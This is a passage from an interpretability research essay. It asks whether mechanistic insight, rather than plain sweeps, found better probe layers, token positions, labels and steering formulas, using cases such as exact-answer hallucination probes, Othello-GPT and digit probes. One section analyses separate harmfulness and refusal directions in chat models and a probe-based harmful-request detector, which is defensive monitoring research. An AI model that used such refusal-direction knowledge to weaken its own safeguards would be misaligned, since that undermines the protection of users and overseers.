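The lens may be more useful for deciding whether to steer a concept at all. Billa built 24 further families with two possible answers each, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood. For each family, he compared the highest lens score at any layer with the strongest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. He suggests giving up on difference-of-means steering if the lens score never reaches 0.05.

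Some of this correlation comes from easy cases, since a concept that the lens cannot read anywhere usually doesn't steer either. Among families whose score exceeded 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on the two models with the weakest results but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three. The lens can also give a false positive. It read odd and even numbers correctly on 27% of prompts at its best layer, but steering barely changed the answer. The steering vector's readout ranked the target word below more than 13,000 others, so the vector was pushing mostly towards irrelevant words.

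A sweep can show that a concept cannot be steered only by failing at every layer. Someone with hundreds of candidate concepts could use the lens to skip most of those failures. They could even screen the concepts on a different model, because lens scores from Gemma-2-2B predicted steering effects on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. A fair comparison would be a steering sweep on the small model, with the results carried over to the large one. That sweep should also be informative if concepts that steer well in one model tend to steer well in another.

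### When one layer is not enough

A sweep over single layers can fail because no single layer works. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Stories in Space*, while studying how Llama-3.1-8B judges the mood of a story. They stopped the story after each sentence and asked the model to rate how happy, sad or frightening it was on a scale from 0 to 10. They also trained probes to predict these ratings from the model's activations while it simply read the story. The probes worked well, and the team chose layer 9 after a sweep over layers.

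They then tried to steer the model by adding the happiness probe's weights to its activations at a single layer, but the ratings didn't change. To find out why, they used probes at later layers to track the added happiness. It was present at the steered layer but faded within a few layers. Bigelow and colleagues attribute this to self-repair, a tendency of later layers to compensate for a disturbance. When they steered seven or eight neighbouring layers, the added happiness lasted through the remaining layers and the ratings changed.

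A sweep over ranges of layers would almost certainly have found this. A model with 32 layers has only 528 possible runs of neighbouring layers, counting single layers as runs of one, and only 25 runs of exactly eight. Ranges were also an ordinary thing to try, since *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* routinely swept blocks of five neighbouring layers. The diagnosis is of some use to a team that had only thought of single layers, because it gives them a good reason to add ranges to their search.

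A search over the form of the vector would have avoided the problem. Bigelow and colleagues found that a difference-of-means vector worked at a single layer and had smaller side effects on other emotions, although its largest effect on the intended emotion was weaker.

This also casts some doubt on the diagnosis. If later layers repaired any push towards happiness, they should have repaired the push from the difference of means too. Perhaps the probe's weights pointed in a direction that detects happiness well but that later layers mostly ignore, like the input directions that Arad and colleagues described. Steering eight layers also adds eight vectors, so part of the improvement could come from greater total strength. A comparison with one layer steered eight times as strongly would help separate these explanations, and would itself be a small search over strength.

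### Explaining a weak layer

In the remaining case, the sweep came first and the mechanism explained an oddity in its results. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. Instead of averaging activations, they used reinforcement learning to adjust each vector so that correct solutions became more frequent. They trained a separate vector for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Every point in the sweep was therefore a full training run, so knowing the right layer in advance would have been much more useful than in Billa's experiments.

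Without steering, the model averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. Steering at layer 16, the best single layer, raised the average to 40.1%, compared with 42.9% when using vectors at every layer together. Steering at layer 23 or 24 raised it to only about 21%, while the neighboring layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5% and 38.2%.

To find out why vectors worked less well at layer 24 than at layer 25, Sinii and colleagues trained new ones at several points between the two layers. Performance largely recovered once they inserted the vector after the layer normalisation at the start of layer 25. The normalisation had evidently limited the effect of vectors inserted before it.

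The explanation adds an option that most sweeps leave out, which is to add the steering vector at a point inside a layer instead of to the residual stream between layers. But it didn't produce a better vector. It made layer 24 usable, which isn't needed when layer 16 is available. The team also located the problem by trying one insertion point after another, so a finer sweep would have found the same fix.

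The search was also easier than the compute needed for each run suggests. Vectors scored above 35% at 25 of the 28 layers, all except 23, 24 and 27. Two layers picked at random would include at least one of those 25 more than 99% of the time, so someone who wanted a good layer, but not necessarily the best, could have stopped after two training runs.

Sinii and colleagues examined the vector trained at the last layer and found that it mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". No comparison of layer scores would have revealed this. When they removed the vector and placed "To" at the start of the answer instead, they got about three quarters of the vector's improvement. Adding the word is even simpler than using a steering vector, but it brings the model to roughly 25%, far below the 40.1% from the layer that the sweep found.

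## Did mechanistic insight find a token position that a search would have missed?

Every prompt passes through the same layers, so a sweep can easily cover them all. Token positions are harder to list because texts differ in length and the important word can come early or late. Researchers can specify a fixed position by counting from one end of the text, such as the last token or the third. They can also specify a content-defined position, which depends on what the text says, such as the token where a model states its answer.

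Suppose we want a probe that detects wrong answers to questions about state capitals. Two of the answers begin "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and "It is Columbia". If each word is one token, the city is the sixth token in the first answer and the third in the second. A sweep can try both positions, but each probe it trains has to use the same position for every answer. If the city is equally likely to be in any of the first ten positions, the best fixed position matches it in only a tenth of the answers. Later tokens also carry some information about the city, so the sweep would still find a probe that partly works, and we couldn't tell from the results that a better one exists.

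A sweep can include a token position defined by content once somebody thinks of it. In the best-known case, a sweep over fixed positions would have missed much of the improvement. But the improvement probably didn't come from mechanistic insight, and a probe that learns which positions to use could probably have found most of it.

### Reading the answer where the model states it

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model had answered correctly. They used four models with seven or eight billion parameters and ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews. Earlier studies had mostly used tokens at the end of the answer or the end of the question. Orgad and colleagues also used the exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, whatever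 comes after them. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford".

Simple rules were enough to find these tokens when only a few answers were possible, but open questions took more work. The team first searched the response for the known correct answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer, gave it up to five attempts, and checked that the result appeared in the response. They dropped the questions for which this failed.

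This procedure finds the answer tokens in correct responses by matching the known answer, but in wrong responses by using a language model. If the two methods tend to pick slightly different tokens, that difference gives the probe information about correctness that it would not have in real use. Someone using the probe doesn't know the correct answer, so they would have to extract every answer with a language model. When Orgad and colleagues tried this on 1,000 trivia questions, extraction succeeded 95 to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

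They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. They used validation data to choose the layer for each position. The table includes some of their strongest results and two of their weakest. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and task | Last token | Token before last | End of question | Exact answer |
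|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, arithmetic | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B, inference | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

A fair comparison is with the best of the three fixed positions, since a small sweep would have found it. Across all 40 combinations of model and dataset, the last token of the exact answer beat the best fixed position by 0.06 on average. The average gain was about 0.07 for three of the models and 0.03 for Mistral-7B. The gain was 0.01 or less in 11 combinations, including three where the exact-answer token did worse. A wider sweep might have found a better fixed position, but that position would still have been the same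 for every response.

Looking only at the exact answer also helped methods that don't use a probe. One simple detector takes the lowest score the model gave to any token it wrote, on the theory that responses with low-scoring tokens are more often wrong. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, its AUC was 0.63 over the whole response and 0.75 over the exact answer alone. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring irrelevant words, which would help even if we knew nothing about the model's internals.

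### Did the idea come from theory or from a heat map?

Orgad and colleagues argue for looking at the exact answer because models usually write long responses, and the last token may have lost the important details. The end of the question is worse in principle, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time with identical activations at that point. These are good arguments, but they rely only on how answers are phrased and on the causal mask.

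The team also trained probes at every layer and at tokens from the end of the question to the end of the response. A heat map of the scores shows a strong signal just after the question, which fades as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer and partly recovers at the end. The paper doesn't record whether the argument or the map came first. But a map that combines thousands of responses can show a peak at the exact answer only if someone has already marked those tokens in each response, so the map probably confirmed the idea rather than suggesting it.

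It is hard to credit the improvement to a mechanistic insight. The main evidence that information about correctness is concentrated at the exact answer is that probes score highest there, so the finding isn't independent of the probes' scores. The final choice of token also came from a small sweep over the first and last tokens of the exact answer and the tokens on either side. The last token of the answer and the one after it did best.

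The routine searches of the time evidently left out the exact answer, even though the general idea of choosing a token position by its content was available. Meng and colleagues had reported in 2022 that edits work best at the last token of the subject's name. But Orgad and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier studies that probed the end of the prompt or the end of the answer, and they describe the exact answer as previously unexamined.

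### What later work kept and changed

Later researchers kept the position and added an explanation of why it works. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how information about correctness reaches the exact answer in 12 models and four datasets. They prevented later tokens from reading the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. It stayed the same for some responses and changed for others, which suggests that in the second group the probe was relying on information carried over from the question.

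Luo and colleagues sorted the responses into two groups by whether the verdict changed, so part of the difference between the groups comes from the sorting itself. A second test, in which they gave the model its own answer without any question, is more convincing. The probe's output shifted a lot for the first group and barely moved for the second. The first group contained more questions about well-known subjects, which the models usually got right. For obscure subjects, the probe relied more on the answer alone.

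Luo and colleagues then built detectors that treat the two groups differently, and report AUC gains of up to 10% over competing methods. This is a more promising case for mechanistic insight, but the gain comes from combining signals at a known position. That position was found two years before the explanation, so the explanation can't have led to it.

The 2024 paper found the peak at the exact answer in nearly every dataset and model, but a probe trained on one type of task rarely did better on another type than a simple score based on the model's output. The position carried over between tasks much better than the direction the probe had learned.

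A long article or biography has no single exact answer, so *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labels every span of text that names an entity, such as a person or a date, as correct or invented. At first, training gives every token its span's label. Because the spans are often longer than the actual error, training later concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each span. An invented span then needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a correct span must score low. In "born in 2002", for example, the probe can learn to rely on the final digits. People therefore choose the span by its content, and training finds the best token within it.

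### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Another finding about positions concerns requests a model ought to refuse. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few special tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template. Earlier researchers had chosen a "refusal direction" by searching over layers and positions, and had read it from the end of the template.

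When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens after harmful requests, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 59%. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, which had nearly always refused, now refused 85% and 81% of the requests. This change in behaviour first suggested that the models decide whether to refuse while reading the template, and that the end of the request might represent something else.

To find out what, they needed examples in which harmfulness and refusal come apart. They collected harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that the models refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" They then scored each activation $h$ by

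$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}}),$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. The vectors $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ are the average activations for ordinary harmful requests that the model refused and ordinary harmless ones that it accepted. At the end of the request, harmful requests scored high even when the model accepted them. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and harmless requests scored high if the model refused them.

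Zhao and colleagues also tested the two directions by steering. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful. Steering towards refusal mostly left it at "No". They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to all tokens, because it had almost no effect otherwise, so the comparison is not perfectly matched.

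Latent Guard, a detector built on this finding, averages $s(h)$ over all layers at the end of the request and flags the request if the result is positive. It needs only 200 example requests and no separate model. The baseline was Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to recognise unsafe content. Across three models and five kinds of difficult request, Latent Guard was more accurate in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in three. It caught 42 to 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasive arguments, while Llama Guard caught at most 18%.

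It did much worse on unfamiliar data. On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 20 to 51% of the unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding about 50 examples from the relevant category raised this to between 83 and 95%.

These comparisons don't show how much the token position contributed, because Llama Guard differs from Latent Guard in almost every respect. A better baseline would be the same detector reading from the end of the template. The clustering results suggest that this baseline would fail on many of the difficult requests, because it would track what the model was about to do rather than whether the request was harmful. Choosing the right position could therefore have improved the detector a lot.

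However, a fixed sweep would have found that position. Each model's template adds the same tokens after every request, so the request always ends the same number of tokens before the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues ran such a sweep, from two tokens before the end of the request to the end of the template. The end of the request was the only position where both kinds of unusual example were grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

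The sweep depends on those examples, though. In ordinary data the model refuses the harmful requests and accepts the harmless ones, so a probe for refusal and a probe for harmfulness would get the same score. The insight gave the team a reason to collect examples that separate the two. With those examples, a team can find the position by trying a handful of tokens.

### Letting the probe learn where to look

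The strongest objection to crediting insight with a position is that nobody may need to choose one. The attention probe, which AlphaEvolve used as its starting point, learns how to weight the tokens. For activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at one layer, a simple version computes

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q^{\top}x_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{q^{\top}x_k}}, \qquad f = w^{\top}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j x_j + b .$$

The query vector $q$ gives each token a relevance score, $q^{\top}x_j$. The first formula turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The second takes the weighted average of the activations and applies an ordinary linear probe to it. Training adjusts $q$, $w$ and $b$ together, using only a label for the whole text.

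If $q$ is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the averaged probe. If the tokens of "It is Columbia" have relevance scores of 0, 0 and 4, the city gets about 96% of the weight. It would get a high score at any position if its activation pointed along $q$. An attention probe can therefore find a position defined by its content, which no sweep over fixed positions can do. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also uses $w$, averaged over three training runs, as the steering direction.

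Attention probes can be much more accurate than linear probes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested both on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probes had to predict which of four options the model would choose on a multiple-choice test. The best linear probe was right 32% of the time, slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. An attention probe reached 88%, compared with 28% for one trained on random labels. Linear probes beat chance only in the later layers and near the end of the text, and only slightly, so a sweep over layers and relative positions would have found almost nothing. However, both kinds of probe used the same training settings, which may not have suited the linear one. One would expect a linear probe to predict the answer more accurately than this near the end of the model's reasoning.

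Other comparisons are less favourable to attention probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its distances from 600 reference points, so that a probe trained on one model can monitor another for harmful responses. Attention probes did consistently worse on these inputs than linear probes that averaged over the response, though the two did about equally well on ordinary activations from a single model. The paper suggests that an attention probe has to learn both which tokens matter and what to look for in them, and that when harmful examples are rare, it has few from which to learn which tokens matter.

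Long texts make it harder for a probe to learn where to look. In the same experiments, training on a balanced mix of harmful and harmless responses brought attention probes close to averaged ones on short responses but left them much worse on long ones. Kramár and colleagues had to train their attention probe on long prompts before it caught most of the attacks in them, and someone who already knows where to look doesn't need that extra data.

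*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) comes closest to a direct test for wrong answers. Its detector uses multiple-instance learning, an established technique for data in which each label applies to a whole group of items. It scores every token in a response and keeps roughly the top tenth, which is two tokens for a response of 15. Training raises the scores of these tokens if the response is wrong and lowers them if it is right. The detector gets no information about where the answer is, yet in the paper's printed examples it picks tokens in or near the exact answer.

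| AUC | First token | Token before last | Last token | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| Mistral-Nemo, TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Mistral-Nemo, SQuAD | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.837 |

Learning which tokens to use raised AUC by an average of 0.018 compared with using the last token. This is much less than the typical gain from exact answers in 2024, perhaps because these responses averaged only 10 to 18 tokens, so the last token was close to the answer. The detector also used the variation among the model's repeated answers to the same question, which may have reduced the gain from choosing better tokens.

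Niu and colleagues criticise the exact-answer method for depending on the language model that extracts the answer, but their main experiments don't compare it directly with their own method. A learned method seems able to replace much of the insight about exact answers, though how much is uncertain. Niu and colleagues also knew about the exact-answer result when they designed their detector. This matters less because it is common sense that only a few words make an answer wrong, and the technique was already available.

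Reading many tokens has drawbacks too. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) tested ACT-ViT, a detector that compresses the activations of a whole response into a fixed number of token slots. Increasing the slots from 20 to 100 raised AUC by only 0.003 on one dataset and 0.012 on another, and took about five times the storage.

A team that sweeps token positions should train a new probe at each one. If it reuses a probe trained at one position, the sweep will favour that position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied directions estimated at the last token to every token, and taking the highest score did worse than reading the last token alone. The paper attributes the loss to the direction not carrying over to other tokens.

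Sometimes no single token holds all the information a probe needs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each activation holds only a compressed version of the text before it, so combining many tokens can recover information that no single one keeps. In such cases, a probe that uses a simple average over tokens would beat a probe at the best single position, even if mechanistic insight had identified that position perfectly.

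### Does training a steering vector remove the choice?

An attention probe learns where to read, but anyone steering a model still has to choose where to add the vector. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this choice matters when the vector is trained directly. A task vector is a steering vector that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt. Researchers usually extract one from the model's activations on a prompt with examples. One method subtracts the last token's activation without examples from its activation with them. Another adds up the outputs of selected attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens.

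Yang and colleagues instead start with an arbitrary vector $\theta$ and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta, L, P),$$

where $x$ is a prompt without examples, $y$ is the right answer, and $L$ and $P$ are the layers and token positions that receive a vector. Each combination of layer and position gets its own vector. The table gives average accuracy over seven tasks on Llama-3.1-8B. The first three rows use the middle layer.

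| Where the vectors go | Subtraction | Attention heads | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last five tokens, at every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |

Extracted vectors nearly stop working at the fourth token, while trained ones lose only five points. A vector trained for the fourth token can take a form that later tokens can use, whereas an extracted vector comes from the last token and may not work at other positions. The researcher still has to choose $L$ and $P$ for training, and some choices are bad. Adding vectors at many layers and positions at once lowered accuracy to 51%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the simplest tasks.

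All of these positions are fixed, so an ordinary sweep could have compared them. Someone who hadn't run a sweep, but used a mechanistic insight to move the vector from the fourth token to the last, would gain about 35 points with extracted vectors but only five with trained ones.

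## Did mechanistic insight find a target or formula that lay outside the search?

A team can list a model's layers and most of its token positions, but not every target a probe might predict or every formula a tool might use. Mechanistic insight therefore has a better chance here of supplying an option that a search would have left out. In the best-documented case, studying a single neuron in a small model of the board game Othello led a researcher to a new target, which linear probes predicted almost perfectly after failing on the old one. But anyone who had trained separate probes on the odd-numbered and even-numbered moves would have found the same target without any theory.

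### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move traps one or more lines of the opponent's discs between the player's own and flips them to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model receives only the names of the squares played, such as "E3", but its first choice for the next move is illegal 0.01% of the time.

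Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to find out whether the model keeps track of the board. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% that similar probes reached on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, got the error down to 1.7%. They concluded that the model's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

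In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but changed the labels, marking each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Both teams probed the same trained model. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
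|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tried | 0.4% |

With the new labels, the linear probe also beat the neural network at every layer for which Nanda and colleagues report both.

### Why one linear probe can't read the colour

Let $s = 1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $s = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p = 1$ if black is about to move and $p = -1$ if white is. The disc is black when $s$ and $p$ are equal and white when they differ, so the product $sp$ gives its colour, with $1$ for black and $-1$ for white.

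Suppose the model stores $s$ along one direction $u$ and $p$ along another direction $v$, so that its activation is $x = su + pv$. A linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ then computes

$$w^{\top}x + b = sA + pB + b, \qquad A = w^{\top}u, \quad B = w^{\top}v .$$

A probe for colour has to give black discs a positive score and white discs a negative one.

| About to move | Disc belongs to | Colour | Probe's score |
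|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player about to move | Black | $A + B + b$ |
| White | Opponent | Black | $-A - B + b$ |
| Black | Opponent | White | $-A + B + b$ |
| White | Player about to move | White | $A - B + b$ |

The two scores for black discs add up to $2b$, and so do the two scores for white discs. The first sum must be positive and the second negative, so no choice of weights works. Telling the probe whose turn it is wouldn't help, because the calculation already lets it use $p$. A probe for ownership needs only a positive $A$, with $B$ and $b$ set to zero.

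A linear probe could still get three of the four cases right. But ordinary training penalises confident mistakes, so if all four cases are equally common, the lowest penalty comes from ignoring the activation and giving black and white even odds. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or 23.5% of all squares. The two teams' linear probes had error rates of 20.4% and 25.0%, so they had learned which squares were occupied but very little about colour.

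A probe with a hidden layer can compute whether $s$ and $p$ agree. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' successful probes had been doing this. If so, the nonlinear step took place in the probe, not in the model.

### How one neuron led to the new labels

The same post, which Nanda published in March 2023, describes about 20 hours of work and quotes from his notes. He started with a general belief that models store features as directions, so he doubted the nonlinear result. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had independently predicted that the probes were computing something from an underlying linear representation. Neither yet knew which labels would reveal that representation.

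Nanda took one game, stopped after 30 moves, and changed only the last move so that one square became illegal for the next player. He then copied the activations of individual neurons from one version into the other. Copying a single neuron in layer 5 restored 75% of the difference in the model's score for that square. He looked at the 30 positions, out of 3,000, where this neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, others had the colours reversed, and within a game the neuron was active on alternate moves. When he swapped the colours on every other move, the disc on D1 always belonged to the opponent and the one on E2 to the player about to move.

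He then wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based", and trained new probes to test this. This is unusually good evidence that the idea for the new probes came from the neuron, because the notes record the finding about the neuron before any probe had tested it. Later work also fits the finding. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's past moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the new labels even from a one-layer model.

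### Would splitting the moves have been enough?

In his first test, Nanda kept the old labels of black, white and empty, and trained one linear probe on odd-numbered moves and another on even-numbered ones, because this took less coding than using the new labels. Both probes were nearly perfect. The odd-move probe also worked fairly well on even moves once he swapped its answers for black and white, and the two probes' directions were almost exact opposites.

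A team with no theory could have run the same test. Given the rules of the game, splitting the data by whose turn it is would have been an obvious choice, and within each half colour has a fixed relation to ownership. The team could then have inferred the right labels from the opposite directions. A search over labels would also have been short. If the labels can differ between even and odd moves, there are only 3! = 6 ways to match the three labels on even moves with the three on odd moves, and one of them swaps black and white.

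It is less clear that anyone would have run this search. Li and colleagues varied the layer and the size of the probe, and broke down the results by how long each square had been in its current state, but they always kept the colour labels. Testing their existing linear probe separately on odd and even moves would have revealed little, since it had failed to learn colour on either, so they would have had to train new probes on each half. They also had little reason to seek a better score, because the neural-network probes had already reached 1.7% error. Nanda kept going because he distrusted such a powerful probe, and a search based only on scores would not have raised that concern.

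But the idea was already in use elsewhere. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which Li and colleagues cite, receives the board with the current player's pieces separated from the opponent's. Nanda later learned that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about models that play Go. Someone who knew how people program board games might well have suggested these labels to Li and colleagues.

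### Easy to test is not the same as easy to list

A fix is easy to test if, once somebody has proposed it, a short experiment can show whether it works. It is easy to list if a competent team would have included it in a search before anyone proposed it. Moving a probe from layer 14 to layer 12 is easy to test and easy to list. The Othello labels were very easy to test, since Nanda's first long training run was enough, but the evidence on whether they were easy to list is mixed.

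A critic can now train the odd and even probes in an afternoon, but to argue that the insight was unnecessary, the critic also has to argue that the split belonged among a search's candidates in 2022. Limited compute would not have excluded it, since trying ten ways of dividing the moves in two would take only 20 probes per layer.

The insight's benefit also depends on which older tool it is compared with. The new labels removed nearly all the error of a linear probe for colour, but compared with the neural-network probe, they reduced the error only from 1.3% to 0.4%. For steering, Nanda and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the model's representation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without intervention, there were on average 2.72 errors per position. Li and colleagues' method, which repeatedly adjusts the activations until a neural-network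 probe's output matches the new board, reduced this to 0.12. Adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" reduced it to 0.10. The insight therefore produced a much simpler steering method with about the same error rate, although the vector has to be added at several layers to work well.

### Reading a number one digit at a time

Probes for numbers are a second case where the target changed. Earlier linear probes could estimate a number's size from a model's activations but rarely recovered its exact value. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, instead trained a separate probe for each digit.

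The idea came from the models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer was 833, the model was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831. These errors suggest that the model handles each digit separately, because if it represented the number as a single quantity, noise would usually produce answers close to the right one.

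Their probes place each digit on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. For a digit $t$ in base $b$, training fits a linear map from the activation to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right),$$

and the angle of the probe's output then gives the digit. Levy and Geva trained on 1,800 numbers below about 2,000 and tested on 200 others. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A single circle for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

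This comparison puts the whole-value probe at a disadvantage. With 2,000 points on one circle, an error of a tenth of a degree is enough to give the wrong number, while a base-10 digit can be off by almost 18 degrees and still be read correctly. Base 9 is a fairer comparison because it also needs four digits for the largest numbers and allows slightly larger errors. It did far worse than base 10, so the advantage of base 10 can't come only from making the task easier.

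A search could easily have found the base. Levy and Geva tried every base from 2 to 14, as well as 1,000 and 2,000, and base 10 is the first that most people would try. Splitting the number into digits is harder to list as a candidate in a search, but the idea came from the model's behaviour, not from examining its internals. The main evidence that the model represents digits separately is the digit probes' score. By the definition used here, mechanistic insight gets little credit for the target in this case.

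The circular probe is a stronger candidate for a formula that lay outside the search. Levy and Geva borrowed it from earlier work by other researchers, who had found that models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. They report that linear probes showed similar trends but were less effective. The circle also suggested a way to steer the model, because reversing both of a digit's circular directions should add 5 to it modulo 10. Applied to the tens digit, this would turn 375 into 325. The method produced exactly the intended number only 10 to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, but a linear intervention did so less than 1% of the time.

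### When knowing the shape helps

Later work built the shape of number representations into the probe more fully. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) examined number embeddings, the vectors that represent number tokens before the first layer. In most models, these vectors form wave-like patterns as the numbers increase. A probe that expresses its output in terms of sine and cosine waves consistently beat the alternatives, including the ordinary regression probe from earlier work. The waves also let the probe predict numbers missing from its training data, which a classifier with a separate category for each number cannot do. A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), reports accuracy above 80% for such probes in all but two of the cases tested, across several models and layers.

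A more flexible probe can sometimes work as well without anyone knowing the shape. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compared circular probes, linear probes and small neural networks on sums with three-digit numbers. Linear probes did poorly, while the other two recovered the model's answer accurately from the deeper layers. As with Othello, a search over types of probe alone would have found a good one. Knowing the shape should help most when labelled data are scarce, because a circular probe has far fewer weights to learn than a neural network.

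Models don't necessarily represent numbers as a circle, either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained circular probes to read the last digit from the number embeddings of models that had learned only addition. Accuracy was 84% for a model trained on nine-digit sums but 11% for one trained on three-digit sums, where guessing gives 10%. OLMo 2 32B was also an exception in the 2025 work. It showed little sign of waves, and the wave-based probe performed poorly on it. A team that assumed a circle in the three-digit model or OLMo 2 32B would have chosen a bad probe and discovered the mistake only by testing it.

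The shape formed by a model's activations determines whether a straight line is a sensible path for steering. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how a model represents a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. The baseline was a difference-of-means vector that pushes the model from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. Halfway, at a mean of 500, the model's predictions were spread much too widely. The activations for the intermediate means lie on a curve, so the straight line passes through states that the model doesn't normally produce. Steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the spread about right.

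Sweeping the strength of the original vector couldn't have fixed this, because every strength moves the activations along the same line. But a team could have computed average activations for 400, 500 and 600 and steered through them in turn. That requires extra labelled examples, as tracing the curve does, but no knowledge that the curve exists. *Curveball Steering* (2026) offers some support for this approach. It reports that nonlinear steering beats a linear baseline in certain cases. To investigate why, it sorts the activations in one dataset into clusters with a standard algorithm, and finds that the best steering direction differs substantially from cluster to cluster. A search that varied the number of clusters could find this without a theory of the representation.

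### Repairing a formula

Insight can also improve the formula a tool uses. The example here is a tool for finding which parts of a model affect its answer, which researchers can use to choose where to steer. Activation patching, of which causal tracing is one version, replaces the activation of a component $n$ on one prompt with its value on a second and records the change in some measure $\mathcal{L}$ of the output:

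$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}(\text{first prompt, with } n \text{ replaced}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{first prompt}).$$

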